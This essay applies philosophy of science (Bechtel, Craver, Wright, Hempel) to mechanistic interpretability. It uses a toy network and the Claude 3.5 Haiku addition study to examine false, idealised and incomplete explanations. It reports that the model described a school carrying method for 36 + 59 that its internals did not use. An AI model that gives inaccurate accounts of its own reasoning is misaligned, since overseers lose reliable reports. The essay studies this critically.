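# When an explanation of a neural network is incorrect: false mechanisms, idealised accounts and the tests that separate them

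## What it means to explain a neural network, and how an explanation can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts that produce its behaviour. A neural network is a large array of simple arithmetical units whose settings come from automated training on data, so its engineers do not write the procedure it ends up following, and mostly do not know it. An explanation of its behaviour is therefore a conjecture, and some of these conjectures are false. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether an account that names the wrong mechanism is an incorrect explanation or not an explanation at all. Interpretability researchers face a practical version of this problem whenever they have to decide whether a proposed account is mistaken or only simplified.

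The problem comes up even with a small sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9, which is the method children learn at school.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model instead used two parallel paths. On one, parts of the model that respond to approximate size combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. On the other, parts that respond to last digits combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1. The researchers also analysed the exchange in which they asked the model about its method, and found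 that the same parts produced the arithmetic answer there.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, suggests that the model may describe the school method because it learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. If that is right, the reply is better evidence of what the training text contained than of how the model did the sum.

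The two-path account is also an inference, though a better supported one. Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute model that was easier to interpret, traced the steps in it, and treated the resulting diagrams as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original. The substitute copies the original imperfectly, and they estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic adds that some of the mechanisms its researchers see may be artifacts of the tools. Either explanation could therefore be wrong, and the answer alone isn't enough to choose between them, because both procedures give 95.

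### The parts of a network

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a type of network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs new tokens one at a time. It is made up of layers, each of which performs calculations on numbers that earlier layers produced. The two main kinds of layer are MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers, which process the information at each token position separately using units called neurons, and attention layers, which move information between positions using units called attention heads. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the main role of attention heads as carrying information forward from one position's stream of numbers to another's. An activation is the value a unit takes when the network processes a particular input. Activations change from input to input, whereas the weights, which set how strongly one unit affects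 another, stay fixed after training.

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "a number ending in 6". An attribution graph shows each active feature as a dot and each contribution of one feature to another as a line. The two addition paths are routes through such a graph.

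A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a given behaviour. The definition includes the claim because a diagram can show any subset, whether or not it carries out the behaviour. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents decomposing models into circuits as the way the field seeks to understand their mechanisms.

Researchers test such claims mostly by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measure how the output changes.

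### Mechanism, phenomenon and description

Explaining a thing by its mechanism is a much older idea than neural networks, and interpretability researchers can borrow a detailed account of it from the philosophy of biology. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen start with the language biologists use. They searched journal titles for "mechanism" together with "protein synthesis" and found 302 results, but found none when they used "law" in place of "mechanism". Biologists explain why something happens by explaining how it happens. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function in virtue of" its component parts, the operations of those parts, and their organisation. The coordinated working of the whole is responsible for one or more phenomena. Their example is the heart, whose parts include chambers and valves. The chambers contract and relax, the valves stop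 blood from flowing back, and the pumping depends on where the parts sit and the precise timing of what they do.

An investigator looks for a system's working parts, the pieces whose operations help explain what it does. Bechtel and Abrahamsen repeat the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that one could dice any system into cubes, but the cubes would not individually perform operations that explain anything. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook apply this idea to neural networks. They argue that researchers should investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists investigate organisms, because the organisation that matters emerged in training and does not appear in the engineers' plans. A network's working parts may be circuits or patterns spread over many neurons, rather than the individual neurons and layers its engineers specified.

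Kästner and Crook illustrate the gain from studying a network's internal organisation with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the influential region of the image would correctly pick out the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found high-level neurons that respond both to images and to written text. This finding makes the mistake easy to explain and makes it possible to predict others like it.

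The phenomenon, the mechanism and the description are easy to confuse. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, over a stated set of inputs. The mechanism is the parts, operations and organisation in the network that produce that behaviour. The description is what somebody writes or draws about the mechanism.

Stating which inputs an explanation covers takes some care. "How Claude adds" might refer to the single prompt 36 + 59, or to all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99, which Lindsey and colleagues used to chart what each feature responds to. It might also include addition in text that isn't written as a sum. The feature that responds to 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. An account of the addition mechanism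 that fits the bare sums could omit citations or be wrong about them, and whether that counts against it depends on which phenomenon it was meant to explain.

The description can also fail while the mechanism stays the same. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline grouped and labelled the features in graphs for about 200 addition prompts. Its labels mostly named digits in the input or something as vague as "numeric context", and almost none named an arithmetic operation. If two paths like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku were in the graphs, a reader would not learn of them from the labels. Such labels are more useless than false, whereas the main concern here is false explanations.

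### A toy network with two explanations

A network small enough to write out in full makes the more serious complaint precise. The input x is either 0 or 1. There are three internal units. Unit A copies the input, so A = x. Unit C also copies the input, so C = x. Unit B ignores it and takes the value +1 or −1 at random. The output is

y = 2A + 0.1B + 0C.

The phenomenon to be explained is how y varies with x on ordinary inputs, meaning runs in which nobody interferes with the units. According to explanation 1, unit A carries x to the output and y = 2A, while according to explanation 2, unit C does this and y = 2C. There are only four kinds of run, so a table can list them all.

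| x | B | Output y | Explanation 1 (2A) | Explanation 2 (2C) | Squared error of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | +1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |

Both explanations have a mean squared error of 0.01. Since y − 2A = 0.1B and B² is always 1, the squared error for 2A is 0.01 on every run, and the same holds for 2C because C = A on every run. If 0 and 1 are equally common inputs, the variance of y is 1.01, so each explanation accounts for about 99 per cent of it. No number of ordinary runs can separate the two explanations, because they make the same prediction every time.

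Yet C has no effect on y, because its weight is 0. A is operative, meaning that it actually produces the phenomenon in this network. C could have produced it if training had left the 2 on C's connection and the 0 on A's. Explanation 2 has some basis, since C does contain an exact copy of x. Its mistake is to assume that the output uses a unit because the unit contains the information.

Behavioural faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is how closely the steps in an explanation match the steps inside the network. The two explanations have the same behavioural faithfulness on ordinary inputs, but explanation 1 has greater explanatory faithfulness.

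The equation for y settles the dispute because it shows that the coefficient of C is 0. Real networks rarely allow such a direct check. Lindsey and colleagues' substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, so a person cannot settle a dispute about it by looking up a single weight. Researchers more often have a candidate circuit and a score for how well it matches the network's outputs, which is like having the table above without the equation.

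The same difficulty arises in networks that were not designed to produce it. *How far can observation take us*, part of a series of posts on how to choose between circuits, describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on the logical operation XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). A network that small has few enough subcircuits (choices of which neurons and connections to keep) for a computer to check them all. Several gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another, so they were not just trimmed versions of a single circuit. Neither adding noise to the inputs nor using inputs far outside the training range, such as a 10 in place of a 1, usefully separated the two leading candidates. The result is only suggestive for large networks, but it shows that comparing outputs can be insufficient even in a case this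 simple.

### Four faults

Explanation 2 is wrong in one of several possible ways. Four are worth distinguishing, because they require different evidence and some are much more excusable than others.

An explanation can name a part that does not exist. In the toy network, an example would be the claim that a unit D carries x to the output. The tools researchers use can introduce this error. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) took a network that computes the absolute value of each number it receives and trained a transcoder on it, a legible stand-in of the same family as the one behind the addition result. When a single input recurred often in the training data (5 per cent of it was enough), the transcoder acquired a feature that responds to that input and produces the matching output, in effect a memorised answer. The original network has no such feature. The transcoder's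 training rewards using few features at once, and one memorised answer replaces three separate calculations. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, but it is hard to dispute that the error can occur, since the original network is known exactly.

Biologists have had the same worry, in one case about a structure that turned out to be real. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, many investigators suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was a product of the staining. Albert Claude and George Palade argued this in 1949, and supported it by making lookalikes from materials similar to the stains. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell concentrates them into small sacs for secretion. Once they knew what the structure did, serious investigators stopped doubting that it was real. The carried 1 in the language model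 Claude's reply may well be a part that does not exist, but the evidence against it is that an incomplete tool failed to find it, which is weaker than the evidence Olah had from a network he could write down.

Explanation 2 is wrong because it names a part, C, that exists and contains x but has no effect on y. Inspecting only what a part contains will always miss this fault, and so will comparing outputs, as the table shows. Changing C while holding A fixed exposes it, which is why so much of the practical work in interpretability consists of interventions.

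A third fault is leaving out an operative part. Explanation 1 has this fault because it does not mention B, which moves the output up or down by 0.1. Such omissions are common in published circuits. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced a two-step route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but they also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin. A diagram with only the two-step route would omit connections that contribute to the answer. They also deliberately leave out features they call "boring", such as those that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. The model needs these features to function, but they do not determine which number it outputs. Whether an omission is a mistake or a sensible simplification depends on what is missing and what the explanation is for.

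Last, an explanation can name the right part and misdescribe what it does. Suppose someone claims that A doubles the input and the output copies A. The claim names the right part and gives the right predictions, but the doubling comes from the weight of 2 on A's connection to the output. Claude's reply about 36 + 59 arguably has this fault as well as the invented carry. It is nearly correct about the ones, because the model does combine the 6 with the 9 on Lindsey and colleagues' account. But Claude described this step as producing 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens, while on their account it produces only the final 5 and the rough-size path supplies the rest.

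Researchers' tools can also introduce errors into an explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test, on a small logical network whose true workings were known, of the type of transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used. The transcoders could rewrite a circuit of several successive steps as a sum of one-step circuits and still match the network's behaviour. This result is a reason to want evidence from interventions on the original model. The two-path account of addition has some evidence of that kind, and the result does not refute it.

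The toy network also shows that scoring explanations by their error can miss serious mistakes. All of the 0.01 error comes from leaving out B, an omission most people would forgive. The error doesn't increase if the explanation replaces A with the idle unit C, invents a unit D that equals x, or credits A with the doubling.

The network does not use the mechanism that explanation 2 describes. But that mechanism could have produced y, and explanation 2 is clear and predicts y on ordinary inputs exactly as well as explanation 1 does. Is it a bad explanation of y, or no explanation at all?

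## Bechtel's argument from incorrect explanations

William Bechtel, a philosopher who studies how biologists explain things, treats mistakes like explanation 2 as evidence about what an explanation is. He holds the epistemic view, that explanations are representations (texts, diagrams, models) people use to understand something. In 2005, he and Adele Abrahamsen defended it against the philosopher Wesley Salmon's ontic view, that the mechanism in the world itself provides the explanation.

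Bechtel and Abrahamsen agreed with Salmon that mechanisms are real systems in nature. They thought this gave mechanisms an advantage over the older theory that scientists explain a phenomenon by deriving it from laws, since that theory's supporters have to say what sort of thing a law is. But they argued that explaining is a cognitive activity, which people carry out with models of mechanisms, and that the mechanisms themselves don't explain anything. They thought this was particularly obvious when an explanation is wrong, since then "one has still appealed to a mechanism, but not one operative in nature".

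Bechtel's draft lecture *Introducing a Philosophical Stance* contains a good example, though he uses it there for another purpose. Between 1900 and 1930, several investigators tried to work out the chemical steps that turn glucose into alcohol in fermentation, using only known substances and known types of reaction. Their best scheme included an intermediate substance that nobody had found in living cells, and adding it to the mixture did not stimulate the overall reaction. They also could not explain what phosphates did, although the reaction needed them when they ran it outside the cell. Around 1930, biochemists discovered ATP and another phosphate compound that stores energy, and within a few years they had a different pathway in which phosphates were essential. Anyone who had used the old scheme to explain fermentation had appealed to the wrong mechanism.

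Bechtel and Abrahamsen's remark about incorrect explanations is a single sentence, and the argument in it has more steps than they write down. It can be set out like this:

1. People sometimes give mechanistic explanations that are incorrect.
2. In those cases the mechanism they describe does not operate in the system, so it isn't there to do any explaining.
3. They have nevertheless offered an explanation.
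4. So what figures in an incorrect explanation is a representation of a mechanism, and not a mechanism.
5. Correct and incorrect explanations are the same kind of thing.
6. So what figures in any explanation is a representation.

Step 5 is missing from the original, but without it the argument would cover only incorrect explanations. The step is plausible because the biochemists who drew the old scheme and those who drew its replacement were doing the same sort of work with the same sort of diagram. Explanations 1 and 2 of the toy network differ by one letter, so it would be strange if one were a piece of text and the other a piece of the network. Step 1 is hard to deny and step 2 more or less defines "incorrect" here, but step 3 is doubtful.

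Bechtel and Abrahamsen add a second argument that does not depend on incorrect explanations. Many mechanisms were at work long before scientists discovered them. Yeast fermented sugar before there were biochemists, so if the mechanism were itself the explanation, the explanation of fermentation would be as old as yeast. They consider this absurd, but a defender of Salmon can accept it. People who hear a strange noise in the attic may say there must be an explanation, meaning that one exists and they haven't found it. The second argument is weaker than the first because it will persuade only someone who already thinks of an explanation as something people produce.

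### What makes an explanation correct

On Bechtel and Abrahamsen's epistemic view of explanation, correct models of mechanisms "accurately describe relevant aspects of the mechanism operative in the world". Whether a model meets this standard depends on the model and the world, not on whether the explanation satisfies its audience.

By this standard, explanation 2 is incorrect because C is not part of the operative mechanism, and it would still be incorrect if every researcher in the field found it convincing. Explanation 1 can be correct even though it leaves out B, provided that B's small contribution is not a relevant aspect. What counts as relevant depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. Explaining why the same x can give either 1.9 or 2.1 requires mentioning B, but explaining why y rises with x does not. C has no effect on y whichever phenomenon the researcher chooses.

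Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, argues that the causal structure of the world can constrain how good an explanation is even if the explanation is made of words. This answers some philosophers of mechanism, who fear that if explaining is basically a matter of communication, explanations can be judged only by standards of good communication. Wright's answer seems right, and it removes what would otherwise be the best reason for people who study neural networks to avoid the epistemic view. They want their explanations to be true of the network, and they can accept the view and still require this.

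### Whether mechanisms explain

Bechtel put the view more strongly in later work. A 2007 chapter by Wright and Bechtel, quoted in Gim's *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited* (2023), describes explanation as "through-and-through an epistemic practice of making the world more intelligible". In *Mental Mechanisms* (2008), Bechtel called it "fundamentally an epistemic activity performed by scientists". These lines mostly restate the conclusion rather than add to the argument for it.

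Bechtel had not always written this way. In *Introducing a Philosophical Stance*, he said the explanation lay in the mechanism's own ability to cause the phenomenon, while language only identified the mechanism's components. Even his paper with Abrahamsen appears inconsistent. Early on, it treats a mechanism as explaining a chemical ratio, though without using that word. In a footnote a few pages later, Bechtel and Abrahamsen thank Cory Wright for convincing them that a mechanism in nature does not itself explain anything. Wright collects many such passages from philosophers of mechanism, including Bechtel, and accuses several of them of switching between the two ways of talking when convenient.

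Both ways of talking could be legitimate if "explanation" has two meanings. As Wright reconstructs it, Salmon's case for the ontic view began with the claim that the word is ambiguous. Salmon held that in one sense it refers to whatever in the world produces a phenomenon, and that this sense is the basic one. If he was right about the ambiguity, Bechtel's argument shows only that explanations in the everyday sense of texts and diagrams are representations, which no one doubted.

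Wright therefore attacks the claim of ambiguity, using tests from linguistics. Explanations and mechanisms do have different properties. When a guitar pickup and a loudspeaker reinforce each other's vibrations until the speaker squeals, the process involves wavelengths and amplifiers, whereas an explanation of the squeal can be true, justified or neither. But Wright admits that just asserting this difference would beg the question, which is why he uses the tests.

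One of these tests uses a word once to cover two cases. You can close your door and your eyes, which suggests that "close" has the same meaning in both. It sounds wrong to say that the mistakes and the patients were committed, because "commit" has a different meaning for each. "Explain" seems ambiguous on this test, since it sounds wrong to say that an investigator and some oxygen canisters explained a plane crash. Other tests suggest that it has one meaning. "That bank is not a bank" can be true if one "bank" means a riverbank, but "to explain is to not explain" is a contradiction on any reading. "Explain" is also a poor substitute for "cause". It makes sense to say that someone could have prevented the cause of a fall, but much less sense to say that they could have prevented its explanation.

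Wright's solution is to treat "explain" as figurative in "the canisters explain the crash", like "refuse" in "the car refuses to start". A sentence that joins a figurative use of a word to a literal one will sound odd even if the word has a single meaning. He argues that when philosophers write that a mechanism explains something, they are using shorthand for a fuller statement that would mention a person and a representation.

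This is a reasonable account of the English, but it doesn't settle the matter because it depends on the judgement that canisters explain things only figuratively, which a follower of Salmon would reject. Wright quotes a warning that the joining test is reliable only for literal uses, but the test was supposed to identify which uses are literal. He also grants that philosophers could stipulate an ontic sense of the word, but he sees no use for one because they already have the word "mechanism".

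Some ordinary sentences also seem to support the other side. The language model Claude said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying a 1. It would be natural, and probably true, to say "Claude's explanation of the sum is not the explanation of the sum." A follower of Salmon would take this sentence to contrast a text with what went on in the model. But it could equally contrast an incorrect text with a correct one. In that case the word "explanation" isn't ambiguous, and the speaker is declining to count an incorrect text as the explanation. This second reading is a problem for Bechtel too, because his argument counts incorrect explanations as explanations.

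### Wrong maps and counterfeit notes

Step 3 of Bechtel's argument is true if an incorrect explanation is still an explanation, as a map with a street in the wrong place is still a map. But if an incorrect explanation is not an explanation at all, as a counterfeit banknote is not money, then the early biochemists offered only something that looked like an explanation of fermentation, and the argument can't use the examples it started from.

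English usage doesn't settle this either. "Incorrect explanation" is an ordinary phrase, and "correct explanation" does not sound redundant, as it should if all explanations were correct. Wright's examples of explaining include students who explain that the dog really did eat their homework. But "explain that" does little more than report what someone said, and "explain why" is more demanding. A historian could call the old scheme an early explanation of fermentation but would not write that it explains why yeast makes alcohol. Wright classes "explain" as an accomplishment term, a word for something a person can complete or fail to complete. He uses this to argue that there is no explanation until someone has done the work of explaining, which leaves open whether the result must also be true.

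*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) divides an explanation into the explanandum, a sentence describing the phenomenon, and the explanans, the sentences that account for it. It sets three logical conditions: the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, the explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs, and the explanans must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. A fourth, empirical condition requires the sentences of the explanans to be true.

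Hempel and Oppenheim considered a weaker condition, that the available evidence should strongly support the explanans, and rejected it with good reason. If scientists accepted an explanation on strong evidence and later findings counted heavily against it, the weaker condition would imply that the explanation was correct at first and became incorrect when the new evidence arrived. Hempel and Oppenheim thought it was better to say that the explanation was probably correct given the earlier evidence, is probably incorrect given the new evidence, and, if it is incorrect, always was. The fermentation scheme, for example, was already a bad account of yeast before around 1930.

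In their more formal treatment, Hempel and Oppenheim use the term "potential explanans" for an account that has the right logical form, whether or not it is true. That form includes a general statement and a particular one that together entail the explanandum, which the particular one alone would not. A potential explanans is an explanans if its statements are also true. In their example, a thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. They explain the drop by the glass, which warms first and expands, making more room for the mercury. Suppose someone claims instead that mercury always shrinks briefly when heated suddenly. Together with the fact that the thermometer went into hot water, this claim also entails the drop. The account has the required form, but the claim is false, so the account is at best a potential explanans.

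This is enough for an opponent of step 3 to reply that the old fermentation scheme was a potential explanation. On this view, potential explanations are not a kind of explanation, just as counterfeit money is not a kind of money.

Refusing to call false accounts explanations would take away one argument that explanations are representations, but it would not support the ontic view that they are mechanisms. Hempel and Oppenheim required explanations to be true and still held that an explanans consists of sentences. Similarly, learning that counterfeit banknotes aren't money gives no reason to conclude that real ones aren't paper.

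Hempel and Oppenheim weren't strict about the word "explanation" either. They introduced their conditions as requirements on a "sound" explanation, and they said the discredited account had never been a "correct" one. Both phrases allow for explanations that are unsound or incorrect. Gim separates the dispute over what explanations are from the dispute over what makes one good, and truth could be a condition of either. If truth is a condition of being a good explanation, an incorrect explanation is a bad explanation, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen suppose.

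A requirement of intelligibility, as well as one of truth, might make "explanation" a success term, meaning a word that applies only when the attempt succeeds. Philosophers who think explanation has nothing essentially to do with psychology often cite enormous descriptions or computer simulations that nobody could follow, and say everyone agrees to call these explanations. Waskan, Harmon and Horne (2014) tested this claim on members of the public and on scientists in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*. Both groups required an explanation to make the thing it explains intelligible. A complete list of a network's weights would fail this requirement, although every entry is true.

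This result supports a link between explanations and the people who use them, so it fits the epistemic view. It gives less support to step 3. Explanation 2 is easy to follow, and someone who believed it would feel they understood y. Wright distinguishes this feeling from understanding itself, and only understanding is a standard that a good explanation has to meet. Someone who thinks C drives the output has the feeling but is mistaken about how the network works. If making something intelligible means producing real understanding, explanation 2 may not make y intelligible.

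### Explanation 2 on both readings

Explanation 2 is an incorrect explanation of y on the wrong-map reading, but on the counterfeit reading it is a potential explanation, and anyone who offers it has not explained y. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement is harder to apply here than it looks, because much of what explanation 2 implies is true.

On every ordinary run, y is within 0.1 of twice the value of C. This true generalisation about the network, together with the fact that C is 1 on a particular run, implies that y is between 1.9 and 2.1 on that run. Whether a regularity in one small network counts as a law is a separate question. If explanation 2 claims no more than this, all its sentences are true and the truth requirement does not exclude it.

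Gim retells a similar case that Salmon used against Hempel. A sharp fall in a barometer is a good predictor of a storm but does not explain it, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. In the toy network, x is the common cause of C and y. Explanation 2 becomes false only when it adds that C carries x to the output, which is a claim about a part and its operation. So a truth requirement is useful in interpretability only if it covers claims about parts and operations as well as the numbers. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's standard covers such claims, since it concerns whether a model accurately describes the mechanism.

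A strict truth requirement would also rule out explanation 1, because its equation, y = 2A, leaves out B and is therefore false on every run. None of the candidate explanations of the toy network would then qualify, even though explanation 1 identifies the right unit and weight. Rewriting the equation as "y is within 0.1 of 2A" would make it true, but researchers who study large networks could seldom do this, because they rarely know exactly how much they have left out. Bechtel and Abrahamsen ask for accuracy only about relevant aspects, which is vaguer but much closer to what a researcher can hope to achieve.

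Both sides of this dispute over the word "explanation" would agree that C does nothing to y and that nobody should rely on explanation 2. They would differ in how they describe work in progress. A researcher who takes the counterfeit reading and has good evidence for a circuit can say only that it is probably an explanation, and may have to take the word back later. That is consistent, and Hempel and Oppenheim accepted it. But researchers need some word for accounts whose truth they have not yet established, and they already speak of rival explanations of the same behaviour, so it is simpler to call explanation 2 an incorrect explanation. *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (Wright and van Eck, 2018) lists odd consequences of the ontic view, including that a phenomenon could never have competing good and bad explanations.

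Bechtel's argument does not need step 3. Imagine a second toy network with the weights of A and C swapped. The sentence "C carries x to the output" is incorrect about the original network but correct about the second. It must be the sentence that is correct or incorrect, because the sentence is the same in both cases while the operative mechanism differs, running through A in the original network and through C in the second. This holds whether or not a false sentence counts as an explanation.

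The revised argument is better than the original, but it establishes a narrower conclusion, that only representations can be correct or incorrect. Carl Craver, the best-known defender of the ontic view, accepts this. He holds that there is also another kind of explanation, which is neither correct nor incorrect because it consists of the causes themselves.

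## The view that explanations are structures in the world

The ontic view began as an objection to Hempel's view that an explanation is an argument showing that people should have expected an event. Salmon (1984), in *Scientific Explanation*, called Hempel's view the epistemic conception. (Bechtel's epistemic view is broader, since it allows diagrams and mental models as well as arguments.) Salmon described two rivals. On the modal conception, which he found in the work of the philosopher D. H. Mellor, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen. On the ontic conception, which Salmon defended, it means showing how the event fits into the patterns of the natural world, which he took to be mainly causal.

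The three conceptions hardly differ in a deterministic world, where an event's causes make it both necessary and predictable. They differ more when chance plays a part. In an example of Salmon's that Wright and van Eck quote, a detector registers 99 per cent of the photons that reach it and never clicks without one. Salmon says that when it clicks, the photon that caused the click explains it. Now suppose the detector caught only 1 photon in 100. A click would be neither necessary nor likely when a photon arrived, but the photon would explain it just as well. Unit B is similar in the toy network, where y = 2A + 0.1B + 0C. Nobody can predict B, but its value of −1 explains why y was 1.9 on some run instead of 2.1.

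The ontic view described so far concerns what an explanation has to show, which treats the explanation as a text. Bechtel could agree with that view. Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, quotes a 1989 passage in which Salmon presents a stronger claim and credits it to the philosopher Alberto Coffa. On this version, whatever produced an event is its explanation, and the statements people call explanations only report it. Such explanations "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Salmon wavered between the two claims. Carl Craver adopted the stronger one in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). In a passage that Wright and van Eck quote, he asks what explains a car accident and lists the ice on the road, the whiskey and the severed brake cables, among other things, but no sentences about the accident.

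### Four senses of "explain"

Craver (2014) gives the fullest defence of the view in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*. He starts with four ways people talk about explaining the action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. One can say that Jon, a neuroscience professor, explains it to his class, or that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the neuron's membrane explains it. One can also say that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations describing how the voltage across the membrane changes, explains it. With some strain, one can say that Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains it, though English speakers would normally say that Jon understands it. So "explain" can apply to a person's act, a cause in the world, a text (Craver includes diagrams, films and lectures) or a mental representation.

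Craver takes these to be different senses of "explain" because it sounds wrong to combine them, as in "Jon and the ion flow explain the action potential". Wright had already disputed what tests of this kind prove. Craver weakens the evidence further in a footnote, where he says that the German verb *erklären* is not ambiguous in this way because it contains the idea of making something clear. But the mechanism of the action potential is the same whichever language describes it. If a language can do without the ontic sense, a theory of explanation can hardly rest on that sense, and English usage can show at most that Craver's way of speaking is allowed.

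Craver has a better reason for setting the ontic sense apart. Lectures, models and mental representations all need somebody to make or use them, but the ion flow would have produced action potentials even if nobody had ever studied a neuron. He therefore holds that ontic explanations cannot be right or wrong, complete or incomplete, abstract or detailed, and writes that "They just are." In the toy network, the connection from A to the output, which has a weight of 2, is part of the network, so it cannot be right or wrong. The equation y = 2A describes that connection, so it can be wrong, and it is off by 0.1 on every run.

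### The lecturer and the black holes

Craver imagines a teacher, Jon, telling his class that black holes in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell, produce action potentials. The lecture succeeds as communication, since the students follow it with excitement and reproduce it in the exam. Craver compares it with two accurate lectures that fail to communicate. In one, Jon assumes knowledge the students lack. In the other, he is clear, but the students are thinking about their plans for later. Anyone who judged explanations only by whether the audience took in the message would have to rank the black-hole lecture above both accurate ones.

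On the ontic view, the explanation of the action potential is the flow of ions itself, which produces action potentials regardless of how anyone describes it. The black-hole lecture is a bad text about that explanation because it does not match the ion flow. The explanation itself, in the ontic sense, cannot be incorrect.

This lets Craver answer Bechtel and Abrahamsen's argument from incorrect explanations. He can accept that the argument applies to lectures and models but deny that it applies to explanations in the ontic sense, which are never incorrect.

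He is less consistent about whether Jon has explained anything. When he introduces the lecture, he says that Jon explains the action potential to the class and that the explanation is false. Six pages later he says that Jon explains his model to the students but does not thereby explain the action potential, and leaves them with an illusion of understanding. This does little damage to his case, because he only needs there to be something in the neuron that the lecture gets wrong, and that is so whether the lecture is a false explanation or not an explanation at all.

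It is harder to see how the example counts against Bechtel, who would also reject Jon's lecture, because he requires an explanation to be accurate about the mechanism operating in the world and no black holes operate in cells. Craver's stated target is the broader assumption that a philosophical theory of explanation can deal only with the form that representations take. He lists Bechtel and Abrahamsen, along with Hempel, among those who share it, which seems unfair to Bechtel and Abrahamsen given their standard of correctness. But Craver is right to attack the assumption, as the toy network shows. The equations y = 2A and y = 2C have the same form and the same error, and are equally easy to follow, so whatever makes the first a better explanation must lie outside the equations themselves.

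### Five ways for a text to fall short

Craver argues that the ordinary standards for judging scientific explanations all depend on comparing a text with what it describes. The most familiar is the distinction between a how-possibly model, which describes something that could have produced the phenomenon, and a how-actually model, which describes what did. Emotional stress might have caused gastric ulcers, as doctors once thought, but the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the actual cause. The language model Claude generated an explanation in which it added 36 and 59 by carrying a 1. This is a how-possibly account, because a network could presumably do the sum that way, but Claude seems not to have.

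A phenomenal model only describes the behaviour. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from air into water, but not why it bends. Craver puts part of the Hodgkin–Huxley model in this class. Hodgkin and Huxley had accurate equations for how easily ions cross the membrane at each voltage but, as they admitted, could not say how the membrane changed. Biologists learned how it changed only when they found channels in it that open and close. For the toy network, "y is about 2x" is a phenomenal model, because it is accurate on every ordinary run but mentions none of the units. Another would be a chart of how often a language model gets sums right, by number of digits.

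Some models predict the phenomenon from something that does not produce it. Craver describes two neurons that both take their signal from a third. The activity of one predicts the activity of the other, although neither affects the other. In the network, the equivalent is the rule that y is always within 0.1 of twice the value of unit C, although C does not affect y. This rule is more tempting to accept as an explanation than a phenomenal model is, because it refers to a real part of the network. Researchers face the same temptation when they train a simple classifier to read some fact off a language model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it.

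A sketch describes a mechanism but leaves gaps. Craver's example divides memory into encoding, storage and retrieval without explaining how the brain does any of them. A sketch can be entirely true and still shallow. "One path estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit" is a sketch of Claude's addition if it doesn't identify the features in each path. Craver sees depth as a continuum, with a model becoming deeper as it lets us answer more questions about how the phenomenon would change if some part of the mechanism were different. Even a detailed attribution graph falls short of full depth, since it shows each feature as a single node that might be broken down further.

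The last fault is including things that make no difference. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but a model that used finger colour to explain somebody's cancer would be a bad one. Hempel's theory could not easily exclude such additions. If a set of statements K entails a description P of the phenomenon, then K combined with any other statement S consistent with K also entails P. One could add Kepler's laws of planetary motion to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and every derivation would still be valid. A diagram that showed both A and C as the units responsible for y would have the same fault. It would fit the outputs as well as a diagram of A alone, so checking the outputs would not reveal the extra unit.

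Only the how-possibly model has to be false. The rule about C is true on every ordinary run, and so is "y is about 2x". Craver's standards therefore require more than truth, and he argues that no rule about the form of a text could supply the rest. A model of parts inside the neuron could have the same logical structure as a general description of the pulse, but the two differ because they are about different things.

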